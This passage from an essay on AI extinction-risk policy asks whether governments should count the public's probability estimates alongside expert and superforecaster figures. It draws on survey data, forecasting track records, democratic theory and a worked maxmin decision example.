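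The answers about aliens and acts of God are weaker evidence against lay estimates, because YouGov set no deadline for those events. Many respondents also see an act of God ending the world as a matter of faith, and a survey researcher has no standard for judging that belief wrong.

Asteroids make a better comparison because scientists can estimate the danger. They can extrapolate from records of thousands of small impacts to large ones, and data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet over the next century at about one in a million. Yet 37 percent of YouGov's respondents were at least somewhat concerned about an asteroid ending humanity, compared with 46 percent for AI. If that many people report concern about a one-in-a-million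 risk, the AI figure is compatible with a risk of one in a million, one in a thousand or one in ten.

The public's ranking of hazards is more plausible than its estimates of how large each risk is. Americans were most concerned about nuclear weapons and world war, and least concerned about aliens. Most people who study extinction would also rank human-made dangers above asteroids. Lay answers may therefore provide some evidence about which risks are larger, even if they provide very little about the size of any of them.

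A defender of the public could reply that these answers express attitudes rather than forecasts. Someone who reports concern about aliens may be joking, or may feel that the world is unsafe in general. Research on political surveys supports this reading. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) offered people small payments for correct answers and for admitting that they didn't know. The gap between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions shrank sharply, so many of the unpaid answers had expressed support for a party. Researchers can't run the same check on extinction forecasts, because a respondent who correctly predicted extinction wouldn't be alive to receive the payment.

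The reply is a defense of the respondents, but it doesn't make their answers useful as evidence. An attitude can still reflect a real danger, as when people come to dislike a road where they have seen accidents. But that requires experience of the harm, and nobody has experienced human extinction. If answers about AI express the same general unease as answers about aliens, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, meaning that people would be about equally likely to give these answers whether the risk was large or small.

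### How well the public forecasts

The public forecasts ordinary questions far better than guessing. It had a Brier score of 0.145 on *ForecastBench*, where lower is better and answering 50 percent to everything would score 0.25. Superforecasters scored 0.111. The public's median forecast once ranked second only to superforecasters, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026). By October 2025 it had fallen to 22nd place as AI models overtook it.

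The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, in a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risks, a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant on the 38 questions that had resolved. That is like coming 97th out of 100. The comparison is somewhat unfair to crowds, since taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even with the same gain from pooling, the public would still trail the typical individual participant. The questions covered climate technology and weapons as well as AI, and the institute gives no separate score for the public on AI.

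The best source on AI is a panel that the institute has surveyed since mid-2025. It includes 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Most of the public sample had already taken part in demanding studies for the institute, and the median member spent 29 minutes on each survey, so they probably thought harder than the average poll respondent. The public mostly expected slower progress than the experts did.

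| Forecast | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2030 | 75% | 50% |
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars in 2030 | 20% | 12% |
| Chance that AI matters at least as much as the printing press by 2040 | 32% | 22% |
| Chance that AI progress up to 2030 is rapid | 23% | 26% |

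The first three rows show medians and the last two show averages. The last row is the exception, with the public expecting slightly more.

Few of these forecasts can be scored yet, but early results favour people who expected fast progress. In spring 2026, the panel estimated the longest software tasks that an AI would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year, with length measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median estimate was 3 hours for the public, 3.4 for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The public expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks in 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and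 2028 for superforecasters. The 2037 date looks very late, because going from 3 hours and 6 minutes to eight hours takes less than one and a half doublings.

Expertise seems to have given little advantage in forecasting the most dramatic event, an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports a survey that asked 277 experts and 1,022 members of the public whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of these problems. The experts' median probability that this would happen by 2027 was 10 percent, and the public gave similar answers. In September 2026, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*, OpenAI published a solution to the problem on the equations of fluid flow. Some forecasters gave low probabilities because the prize's rules require a two-year wait,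 so the 10 percent reflects more than their views of what AI could do.

Experts have also made large errors. In late 2025, the panel's median expert expected the best AI to score 14 percent on a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. AI had also won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, though experts in the 2022 tournament had given this only an 8.6 percent chance and superforecasters 2.3 percent.

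The panel also offers a rough test of whether the public's views respond to events. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology like credit cards and 8 is one like electricity. The average rose by 0.39 among superforecasters, 0.20 among experts and only 0.07 among the public. The experts may have overreacted, but it's hard to argue that lay answers track the state of AI closely if they barely changed over nine months of rapid progress.

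### Slower progress but more danger

These forecasts make the public's high estimates of extinction harder to understand. Extinction from very advanced AI requires that someone builds it, so

$$p(\text{extinction}) = p(\text{advanced AI}) \times p(\text{extinction} \mid \text{advanced AI})$$

The panel's median expert gave an 80 percent chance that artificial general intelligence, which would outperform most professionals at most non-physical work, would arrive before 2100. Combined with the 3 percent median for extinction from the 2022 tournament, this implies that such AI has a little under a 4 percent chance of wiping out humanity. A member of the public who thought advanced AI only 50 percent likely but put extinction at 15 percent would be giving it a 30 percent chance of killing everyone if it arrived. This is only an illustration, because the figures come from different surveys and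 the 50 percent is hypothetical. But if the public expects less progress in AI than experts do, its higher extinction estimates must come from a belief that advanced AI would be more likely to kill everyone if it arrived.

That view could be right, because whether companies and governments would control a powerful technology is partly a question about institutions, and AI researchers have no special training in those. But the public is also more pessimistic about AI in general. Only 42 percent of the panel's public members expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5 percent of experts and 69.8 percent of superforecasters. A high estimate of extinction risk may partly reflect a general dislike of AI.

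Selecting the most accurate forecasters among the public wouldn't settle how large the risk is. Murphy and colleagues compared people's forecasts about AI with their accuracy in other studies and found only weak correlations, from −0.2 to 0.27 depending on the question. More accurate forecasters gave slightly lower forecasts on some questions and slightly higher ones on others.

### If nobody's numbers are reliable

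Nobody has a track record of predicting extinction, including those who criticize lay estimates. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability only with similar past cases, a theory, or personal judgement backed by a record of success. No past cases resemble extinction from AI, and nobody has a theory of AI's development and control that could support a probability as physics does for asteroids. They also doubt that a record of success on other questions carries over to this one. For example, someone who was excellent at predicting elections would still need to give evidence for a prediction that aliens will land within a year.

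*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that even experts who know AI systems well have no record of predicting artificial general intelligence. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that people's accuracy on short-range questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks. The forecasts of the most accurate quarter of participants therefore could not show whether the worried or the unworried were right.

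If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a government might decide to set its bounds wider than the range of expert opinion. But it would do so because of ignorance about the risk, and it could do that without polling the public. Their argument gives no reason to prefer 15 or 26 percent as an upper bound over 10 or 40.

Their list of biases is also limited to reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk. They deliberately leave out reasons for underestimating it because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict AI. That may be a fair rule for a policy debate, but someone choosing a lowest and a highest plausible probability needs to know about errors in both directions.

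### Outsiders without a stake

Lay estimates may have an advantage over expert ones because most people have no career in AI. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people become AI researchers partly because they believe AI can change the world, and that giving a high probability of doom has become a way for people who work on AI safety to signal their identity. Employees of AI companies have an incentive to give low estimates, since their company shares would lose value if governments halted development.

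Forecasts of AI progress show little sign of such effects. In the institute's panel, 28 percent of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, twice the share among those invited, but giving them less weight did not meaningfully change the results. Academics, company employees and policy specialists also gave similar forecasts. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between groups (7.8 percent) were statistically significant, when chance would produce about 5 percent. Careers may influence opinions on extinction more, because there is less evidence to check those opinions against.

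Even if career interests do bias expert estimates, the public's neutrality wouldn't make it informed, just as a juror with no connection to the defendant still has to hear the evidence. A government would have reason to discount some expert estimates, ideally for a bias whose direction is known, but not to count lay estimates as evidence. The public isn't entirely neutral either, since many people fear for their jobs.

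### What experts leave out

The psychologist Paul Slovic makes a more positive case for listening to the public. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), he compared how experts and lay people ranked the risk of 30 activities and technologies. College students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power first, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' ratings closely followed expected yearly deaths. Lay people could estimate yearly deaths fairly well when asked, but their judgements of "risk" also depended on other features, such as whether a hazard is dreaded, uncontrollable, new, poorly understood or a threat to future generations. Slovic concluded that the public's idea of risk is richer than the experts' and includes legitimate concerns that experts usually omit.

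Extinction from AI has nearly all of the features that Slovic identified as raising public concern about a hazard. These features could explain the concern even if the probability of extinction is tiny, which pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1. Most of them describe how bad a hazard is, or how unfairly it falls on people, rather than how likely it is. In an expected-value calculation, they belong in the value assigned to extinction. A government that also raised its probability estimate because of them would count the same dread twice.

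Poor scientific understanding does bear on probability. If lay people are uneasy partly because nobody understands how AI systems work, they have noticed a real reason to distrust precise estimates. Slovic's work therefore supports wider bounds where experts are overconfident, but it doesn't support using a lay percentage as a bound. His finding that people estimate deaths fairly well applies to hazards that cause deaths every year, which the news reports.

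### People who use AI

The best argument for using lay estimates would be that ordinary people have evidence of their own. Frequent users of AI might have some, since 63 percent of them were concerned about extinction in YouGov's 2023 survey, compared with 37 percent of non-users. Their answers would be evidence about the risk if using AI had taught them something about its dangers that experts had missed.

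Age probably explains part of the gap between AI users and non-users. Sixty percent of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30 percent of those aged 65 and over, and young people are presumably more likely to use AI. The age gap was about as large for asteroids and alien invasions, so using AI is unlikely to have caused it. But age is unlikely to explain the whole user gap. It would produce a 30-point gap if every user were under 30 and every non-user were 65 or over, and the real groups must overlap a great deal. People who were already worried about AI may also have been more eager to try it.

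It's also unclear what users could have learned about the risk. In April 2023, a person using ChatGPT could see that it wrote fluently and made things up, but not whether a far more capable successor would escape human control. And if familiarity with AI revealed the danger, experts should be more pessimistic than the public about its effects, but the institute's panel found them less pessimistic. The panel question was about AI's overall impact, so the result doesn't rule out that familiarity gives some insight into extinction risk specifically.

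A pollster could test the idea by comparing the estimates of AI users and non-users of the same age, education and general anxiety, and then asking the worried users what they had seen. If they described failures that experts didn't know about, a government would have reason to take their estimates seriously, though it would learn more from the descriptions than from the percentages. If the two groups' estimates still differed after this matching, that would also be a reason to give frequent users' estimates more weight than other people's, which an average over the whole public doesn't do.

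## Does democratic legitimacy require counting the public's estimates?

A government might accept that the public's estimates carry little evidence about AI and still think it has to count them, because members of the public are among those who would die. The argument goes like this:

1. Extinction would kill everyone, so everyone bears the risk.
2. People who bear a risk deserve a say in whether others may impose it on them.
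3. The bounds on the probability of extinction help to determine which policy a government chooses.
4. So the public's probabilities belong among those that set the bounds.

The argument that democratic legitimacy requires counting the public's estimates also assumes that having a say in a decision includes having a say in the estimates behind it. Most of the dispute is about that assumption, but the argument's other premises also prove less than they seem to.

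### Bearing a risk

Extinction would kill everyone, but people don't gain equally from risking it. A few AI companies are taking that risk, and if all goes well, they would keep most of the profits and their owners could make fortunes.

Physicists faced a similar complaint around 2000, when some people feared that a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory could create a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. Two groups of physicists calculated upper bounds on the probability, one of which was 1 in 50 million. With six billion people alive, that bound allowed for 120 expected deaths. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent objected that the scientists whom laboratories consulted were also deciding, by their own standards, how much risk was acceptable. Asking the public to estimate the probability would not have answered his objection,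 because it was about who decides what risk is acceptable.

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that a small and unrepresentative group has defined existential risk for everybody else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential definition counts a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. This puts a billion years of sustainable and fair human life without major technical progress in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp think few people would agree. They want citizens' assemblies to examine policies on existential risk and ordinary people to approve those policies, because ordinary people will bear the risk.

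This is a strong argument for giving the public a say in which futures count as disasters and which risks are worth taking, but a much weaker one for using the public's estimates of the probability of extinction. Whether humanity is extinct by 2100 doesn't depend on how much anyone values technological maturity, and Cremer and Kemp recommend separating the science of extinction risk from the ethics. They also claim that more diverse groups would make better predictions, but that is a claim about evidence rather than legitimacy, and it rests on research about people solving problems together, which poll respondents don't do.

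Cremer and Kemp also give a reason to be wary of putting public fear into an official estimate. They warn that governments, which have often used security threats to justify emergency powers, could use a threat of extinction to justify extreme ones. If the official upper bound rose whenever the public became more afraid, a government that wanted such powers could cite the higher bound to justify them.

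The premise that people deserve a say in the risks they bear also needs limits. If it required everyone's consent, nobody could drive a car, since every driver puts pedestrians at some risk. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that people have a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that this right is overridden when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Pedestrians accept traffic partly because they also use ambulances and buses. On this view, a government that permits dangerous AI would have to show that the people at risk share fairly in the benefits. Meeting this demanding condition doesn't involve anyone's estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

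The premise about bounds is only sometimes true, since a higher upper bound matters only if it crosses the break-even point. Lawmakers can also act without estimating probabilities. In 1958, the US Congress banned food additives that had been found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the risk. Legislators who feared extinction from AI could pass a similar law without agreeing on a number.

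### A say in the decision or a say in the estimate

A surgeon may not operate without the patient's consent, even if the patient's reasons for refusing are poor. But the patient's guess about the death rate doesn't go into the surgeon's estimate, and nobody thinks this violates the patient's rights. The patient is entitled to an honest account of the risk, including any disagreement among doctors. If one surgeon estimates a 1 percent chance of death and another 5 percent, the patient can decide whom to trust, or plan for the worse figure.

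Political philosopher David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) defends giving citizens the kind of control a patient has. Estlund argues that knowing better doesn't give anyone a right to rule. His reply to experts who claim that right is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" So AI researchers can't claim the decision for themselves just because they understand AI. But Estlund grants that the expert may be correct, so his reply gives no reason to change the expert's estimate. He also thinks that democracy has authority partly because its procedures tend to produce better decisions than chance would. If so, a government that used unreliable numbers in its calculations in the name of democracy might make its decisions less legitimate.

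Thomas Christiano bases democracy on the equal standing of citizens. They have equal votes because their interests matter equally, but this doesn't make their beliefs, including their estimates of AI risk, equally reliable. *The Rule of the Many* (1996) gives citizens the job of choosing society's aims and leaves officials and experts to work out the means. Christiano later described expert opinion as a filter that lets politicians rely only on theories with respectable support among experts. For AI, the filter would admit an estimate of 12 percent, since a quarter of the experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave that much or more. It would exclude a figure that only poll respondents had given.

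Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studied why people dread some hazards more than others, doubts that anyone can separate facts from values this neatly. In *The Psychology of risk*, he sets out the view that risk is inherently subjective and doesn't exist "out there", independent of human minds and cultures. He gives the example of American coal mining, where accidental deaths between 1950 and 1970 fell per ton of coal but rose slightly per employee. Whether mining became safer depends on which measure one uses, and choosing a measure is a value judgement.

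Slovic is right that different ways of counting deaths can give conflicting answers about coal, but his point applies less to extinction, because the counts can't conflict if everyone dies. Values still influence which scenarios researchers study and how far ahead they look. But once a government has decided to ask about extinction by 2100, the correct answer doesn't depend on anyone's values.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks much of Slovic's research actually supports relying on experts. *The Laws of Fear* (Sunstein 2001) describes a late-1980s project in which the US Environmental Protection Agency compared the public's concerns with those of its own experts. The public's top five health concerns included radioactive waste and radiation from nuclear accidents, neither of which the experts ranked at all. Indoor radon and indoor air pollution were at the bottom of the public's list,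 but the experts rated both as high risks. The agency noted with concern that its policies and spending seemed to follow the public's priorities. If the experts were right, the public was getting less protection than it could have had for the same money. In a later book, *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein argued that a democratic government should respond to its citizens' values but not to their factual mistakes.

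People can also accept the experts' figures and reject their priorities. Sunstein quotes Joe Biden, who said as a senator in 1994 that Americans know coal dust kills more people than nuclear reactors do, but fear reactors more. Biden thought it presumptuous of political scientists to assume that better information would change such values. A government could respect this preference by spending more to prevent a death from radiation than a death from coal dust, while still acknowledging that coal dust kills more people.

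Dan Kahan, Slovic and two colleagues replied to Sunstein in *Fear of Democracy* (2006) that people's values are hard to separate from their mistakes about risks, because cultural values shape what they believe about risks. The same may be true of AI, since liberals' greater concern about extinction could partly reflect a different attitude to large companies. If so, it would be better to ask people about large companies directly. If the government instead raised its official probability that everyone will die because people dislike corporate power, it would be responding to a real preference by misstating a fact.

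### Trouble in Happyville

Economists have a version of this debate, over whether regulation should follow the risk people perceive or the risk the evidence supports. Portney (1992), in *Trouble in Happyville*, imagines a town of 1,000 adults with a natural contaminant in its drinking water. Every adult believes it may be causing the town's high cancer rate, and would truly pay $1,000 a year to have it removed. The town's director of environmental protection asks the ten best risk assessors in the world to test the contaminant. All ten, including several who work for an activist group against environmental cancer, find no sign that it causes cancer, even at much higher doses. The director explains this skilfully, but the residents distrust officials and are still frightened. Portney asks whether the yearly benefits of cleaning the water are $1 million, zero or something in between.

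The case for $1 million is that economists usually measure a benefit by what people would pay for it. But the $1,000 each resident would pay depends both on how much they value preventing a death and on how dangerous they believe the water is. Suppose they think it gives each of them a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying every year. If they would each pay $1,000 to remove that risk, they value preventing one death at $10 million. A director who kept this value but put the risk at 1 in 10 million would calculate a benefit of $1 per resident, or $1,000 for the whole town.

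Portney then changes the story so that a company has polluted the water, researchers have used a survey to estimate what residents would pay, and someone has sued the company. Making the company pay $1 million a year in damages seems harder to accept, even for a person who put the benefits at $1 million, because the company would be paying for a harm that the experts can't find. Restrictions on AI resemble the lawsuit more than the original story, since they impose costs on companies and users who may not share the public's fears.

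Some economists would still count the full $1 million. Law & Liberty's *Can Behavioral Economics Justify the Unbound Regulator?* quotes Dudley and Mannix, who argue that cost-benefit analysis should reflect what consumers think, rather than what a regulator believes they should think. They point out that governments don't overturn elections when voters are biased, and conclude that governments shouldn't correct consumers' preferences either. Their argument works quite well for the original Happyville, where everyone agrees and the residents are spending their own money. It works less well for bounds on a probability, because an election decides who will govern and doesn't establish what is true.

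Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Regulation in Happyville*, compare two directors of a town whose residents believe their water is dangerous. A populist director judges welfare by the residents' beliefs and cleans the water. A paternalistic director believes the water is safe, but he may also clean it because he has to consider how residents respond. Suppose each of 1,000 residents spends $300 a year on bottled water, and cleaning the supply would cost $200 per resident a year. If the treatment persuaded them to drink tap water again, it would save the town $100,000 a year, even though the water was never dangerous.

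A government that considered AI safe might still demand safety tests if people would otherwise be too frightened to use AI for medical advice. It would be using the public's beliefs to predict how people behave, without changing its own estimate of the risk. In *Regulating an agent with different beliefs*, Salanié and Treich found that the best change in policy often depends on how far people's beliefs are from the regulator's, not on whether people overestimate or underestimate the risk. The best response therefore isn't always to move policy in the direction of the public's fears. Adding the public's estimates to a set of priors works differently, because a high estimate can only raise the upper bound and a low one can only reduce the lower bound.

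The economist Olof Johansson-Stenman gives another reason to take mistaken fears seriously, which is that fear is itself a form of suffering. Johansson-Stenman (2008), in *Mad cows, terrorism and junk food*, makes people's well-being depend on both the objective risk and the perceived one. A simplified version is

$$W = -\,p\,L - c(q)$$

where *p* is the objective probability of a harm, *L* is the loss if it happens, *q* is the probability that people perceive and *c*(*q*) is the cost of their fear. Cleaning Happyville's water would be worth something if it reduced *q*, even with *p* at zero.

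The cost of people's fear of AI extinction is probably small compared with the expected harm from extinction itself. About 18 percent of American adults, or nearly 50 million people, are very concerned about AI ending humanity. If each of them would pay $100 a year to stop worrying, their fear costs about $5 billion a year. If each American life is worth $10 million, a yearly extinction risk of about 1.5 in a million has the same expected cost, counting only American lives. The experts' median estimate of 3 percent by 2100 implies a yearly risk more than 250 times as high.

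A government that wanted only to reduce fear could run a reassuring advertising campaign and leave AI as dangerous as before. Johansson-Stenman's approach avoids this because it counts the objective risk too. In an earlier paper, *Should policy be concerned with objective or subjective risks?*, Johansson-Stenman assumes that policy should serve people's expected welfare rather than their preferences, and accepts that this sometimes means a degree of paternalism.

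### Experts for the facts, the public for the values

These positions suggest a compromise in which experts supply the probabilities and the public decides how to act on them. Citizens or their representatives would decide the highest tolerable risk, how much weight to give the worst case when experts disagree, and how bad extinction is compared with other losses. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), Philip Kitcher proposed something similar for research. He wanted research priorities to reflect what citizens would choose after learning about the options and one another's needs, rather than their uninformed preferences. Citizens could then direct more money to studying extinction risk without voting on the results.

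The tolerable risk and the badness of extinction are closely connected. If a new AI system brings a gain of *G* when all goes well and a loss of *L* when everyone dies, building it has a positive expected value only if the probability of extinction is below

$$p^* = \frac{G}{G + L}$$

In the toy case, *G* is 10 and *L* is 490, so the threshold is 2 percent. Citizens who said they would tolerate only 1 percent would be implying a loss of 990. A government that asked citizens for both the threshold and the loss could therefore get contradictory answers.

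Governments already set limits on tolerable risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive says an industrial hazard should expose a member of the public to at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. If the risk is the same every year, the experts' estimate of 3 percent by 2100 comes to about 4 in 10,000 a year, well over that limit, and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent comes to about half of it. A limit meant for individual deaths is presumably too lax for a risk of killing everyone, and both estimates would far exceed a limit of 1 in a million a year. The choice of limit could therefore determine whether the risk is tolerable even though the forecasters disagree about its size, and the public has every right to influence that choice.

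Polls haven't yet measured these values well. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. In it, 66 percent called potential human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 65 percent said the same about power becoming concentrated in whoever creates the technology. People rated each reason separately, so they may consider extinction far worse than concentrated power.

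The same survey asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations ranked highest, and AI companies ranked fourth. People who would let scientific bodies make the decision would be unlikely to insist on supplying the probabilities themselves. However, the people who knew least about what AI can currently do were the most likely to choose the companies.

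### Deciding whose estimates count

A critic of the compromise can point out that choosing whose estimates enter the set of priors is also a value judgement. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how much evidence a scientist should demand depends on how serious a mistake would be. A manufacturer needs to be surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Similarly, leaving out a pessimistic estimate that turns out to be right could lead to everyone's death, while including one that turns out to be wrong could delay useful technology. Experts have no special authority to weigh those mistakes against each other.

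The admission rule can also matter more than the public's choice of how cautious to be. Suppose citizens chose to put 30 percent of the weight on the worst case. In the toy case, with a lowest prior of 0.5 percent, the government would allow the new system if the highest prior were 3 percent and forbid it if the highest were 20 percent. Citizens would have chosen the same level of caution both times, so the outcome would depend on whoever decided whether to admit the 20 percent estimate.

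In *Risk and Rationality* (1991), Kristin Shrader-Frechette argued that experts can't avoid value judgements when the evidence is thin, so the public should take part in evaluating risks. She thought that when nobody knows whether a technology is harmful, approving a dangerous one is worse than rejecting a safe one. She also proposed commissioning several assessments based on different ethical assumptions, so that citizens can see how much the results depend on those assumptions. But she wanted to rank experts by the accuracy of their past predictions, so she wasn't proposing to treat every opinion alike.

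In *Politics and Expertise* (2021), Zeynep Pamuk proposes a court in which scientists argue opposing sides before a jury of lay citizens, who can question them directly. The jurors would contribute their judgement of the arguments rather than an estimate they held before hearing them.

The objection succeeds against a panel of experts that sets its own admission rule and answers to nobody, but it doesn't follow that lay estimates have to be admitted. Legislatures write the rules of evidence for courts, but that doesn't entitle legislators to testify about crimes they didn't see. A legislature could likewise require regulators to include estimates from the most worried tenth of qualified forecasters, which would be a defensible way of being cautious. It could even require them to include the public's average estimate. Such a law would be legitimate because elected representatives had passed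 it, but democratic legitimacy doesn't require them to pass it.

### Polls, elections and public buy-in

Polls may also be a poor way of giving the public a say. The best defence of them is in the political scientist Sidney Verba's *The Citizen as Respondent* (1996). Donating to campaigns and writing to politicians take money, time or skill, so politicians hear most from people who have plenty of these, whereas a good random survey gives everyone the same chance of being heard. Polls on AI often don't give everyone that chance, because they rely on people who chose to join a panel. Adam Berinsky showed in *Silent Voices* (2004) that leaving out people who say "don't know" can also bias a poll, since they may lean a different way from those who give an opinion. That could matter for AI, because many people aren't sure how concerned they are about extinction.

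Elections let people remove a government, but voters have to choose between whole programmes. Few voters rank AI among their top issues, so an election result is weak evidence of what the country wants done about it. Legislators can question experts, negotiate details and answer for the outcome, although AI companies can lobby them. Polls are a useful check on legislators because they can show that most people want something their representatives are ignoring. Pollsters can do this by asking which policies people support, and don't need to ask how likely people think a catastrophe is.

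The most prominent recent demand for public consent to advanced AI takes this approach. On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released a statement with well over a thousand signatories (Fortune, 2025). It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in" (full text in the institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin, 2026).

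The statement leaves the judgement of safety to scientists and requires only agreement from the public. This could give the public more power than adding its estimates to a set of priors would. If most people refused to agree because they put the risk at 30 percent, the prohibition would stay in place even if every scientist put it at one in a million. So a mistaken belief can still decide the outcome, as in any vote. But the scientists' estimate would remain on record, and anyone trying to change the public's mind could cite it.

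Requiring buy-in only for building superintelligence favours the side that wants to wait. Someone with a fatal illness that advanced AI might cure also bears a risk if it is delayed, but the statement doesn't require their consent to the delay. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 83 percent called curing diseases a good reason to develop AI that performs as well as human experts.

It's also unclear how a government would know that it had buy-in. The institute released the survey together with the statement, and its president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His figure apparently comes from the 5 percent who supported the unregulated status quo. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30 percent of Americans thought superhuman AI should never be developed, and another 34 percent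 wanted it only once someone had confirmed it was safe and controllable. Together they make up 64 percent, a clear majority for caution but much smaller than 95 percent. Bryson Gillette classed 16 percent as ambiguous and another 16 percent as supporting continued development under current conditions.

### National samples and a worldwide risk

Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained that AI developers had not been "asking humanity if this is OK" and added that the institute had asked. The institute polled 2,000 adults in the United States, which has about 4 percent of the world's population. Most other polls on extinction from AI cover the United States or Britain, which together have about 5 percent.

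We can learn almost nothing from these polls about what humanity as a whole believes. Suppose the average American puts the probability of extinction at 26 percent, as in Rethink Priorities' survey. The world average could then be anywhere from about 1 percent, if everyone else answered zero, to about 97 percent, if everyone else answered 100 percent. Neither extreme is plausible, but only surveys in other countries can narrow the range. Such surveys are feasible. In the 2019 World Risk Poll for Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity, interviewers asked people in more than 140 countries whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their own country over the next 20 years, though they didn't ask about extinction.

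If people should have a say because they bear the risk, as the argument from legitimacy holds, then these gaps are a serious problem. A farmer in Bangladesh would die in an extinction just as an American would, but has less chance of sharing the profits from AI. In *The perpetual technological cage*, a signatory of the superintelligence statement argues that unless superintelligence is developed under a global consensus, everyone will share the risks but not the benefits. The political theorist Robert Goodin argued more generally in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that if everyone whom a decision might affect should have a say in it, then nearly everyone in the world should have a say in many decisions.

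One could defend polling only Americans by replying that the American government answers only to them, because only they have to obey its laws and pay its taxes. But then people deserve a say because the government has power over them, rather than because AI might kill them. That is a good reason to let Americans decide how their government regulates AI companies, but a much weaker reason to let their estimates represent a danger to eight billion people.

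Even a poll of every adult in the world would leave out children, who are about 30% of the population and would lose the most years of life in a catastrophe.

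## How do the bounds and the decision change when lay estimates are admitted?

A government that counts the public's estimates must still choose a rule for which ones to admit. Depending on the rule and the poll, lay estimates can leave its decision unchanged, reverse it, or widen the bounds so much that any evidence would be consistent with them.

Suppose the government is considering a safety measure, such as compulsory testing of advanced AI systems. The measure costs 1 percent of the value at stake, whether or not a catastrophe follows, and removes a tenth of the risk of extinction by 2100. If the value at stake is 100 units and the probability of extinction is *p*, doing nothing is worth 100(1 − *p*) and the measure is worth 100(1 − 0.9*p*) − 1. The gain from the measure is the difference between them:

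$$100(1-0.9p) - 1 - 100(1-p) = 10p - 1$$

The measure therefore pays only if *p* is above 10 percent.

### With and without the public

The government's starting set contains two historical figures from the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent for extinction from AI by 2100 and the experts' median of 3 percent. Both were recorded after four months of discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other in that time. The medians still fell from 0.5 and 6 percent, the opening figures Karger gives in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

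The closest newer figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey. Experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity was 2 to 10 percent, depending on the pace of AI progress. In 2022, experts thought such a catastrophe was four times as likely as extinction. If that ratio still holds, the new figures imply an extinction risk of roughly 0.5 to 2.5 percent, so the old range may not be far out of date.

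Both options are worth less when extinction is more likely, so a government using maxmin evaluates both at the upper bound. With an upper bound of 3 percent, doing nothing is worth 97 units and the measure 96.3, so the government rejects the measure. Adding the public's median of 15 percent from Rethink Priorities' survey raises the upper bound to 15 percent. Doing nothing is then worth 85 units and the measure 85.5, so the government adopts the measure.

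The government could instead have used estimates from the graduates whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed. When they answered in percentages, their median was 2 percent, which lies inside the existing range and changes neither the bounds nor the decision. When they answered in odds, their median was 1 in 30 million, which lowers the lower bound almost to zero but leaves the upper bound at 3 percent, so the government still rejects the measure. All three lay figures come from Americans answering online about the same event, but only one changes the policy.

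Under alpha-maxmin, the government in effect acts on a blend of the two bounds:

$$p_\alpha = \alpha\,p_{\text{upper}} + (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{lower}}$$

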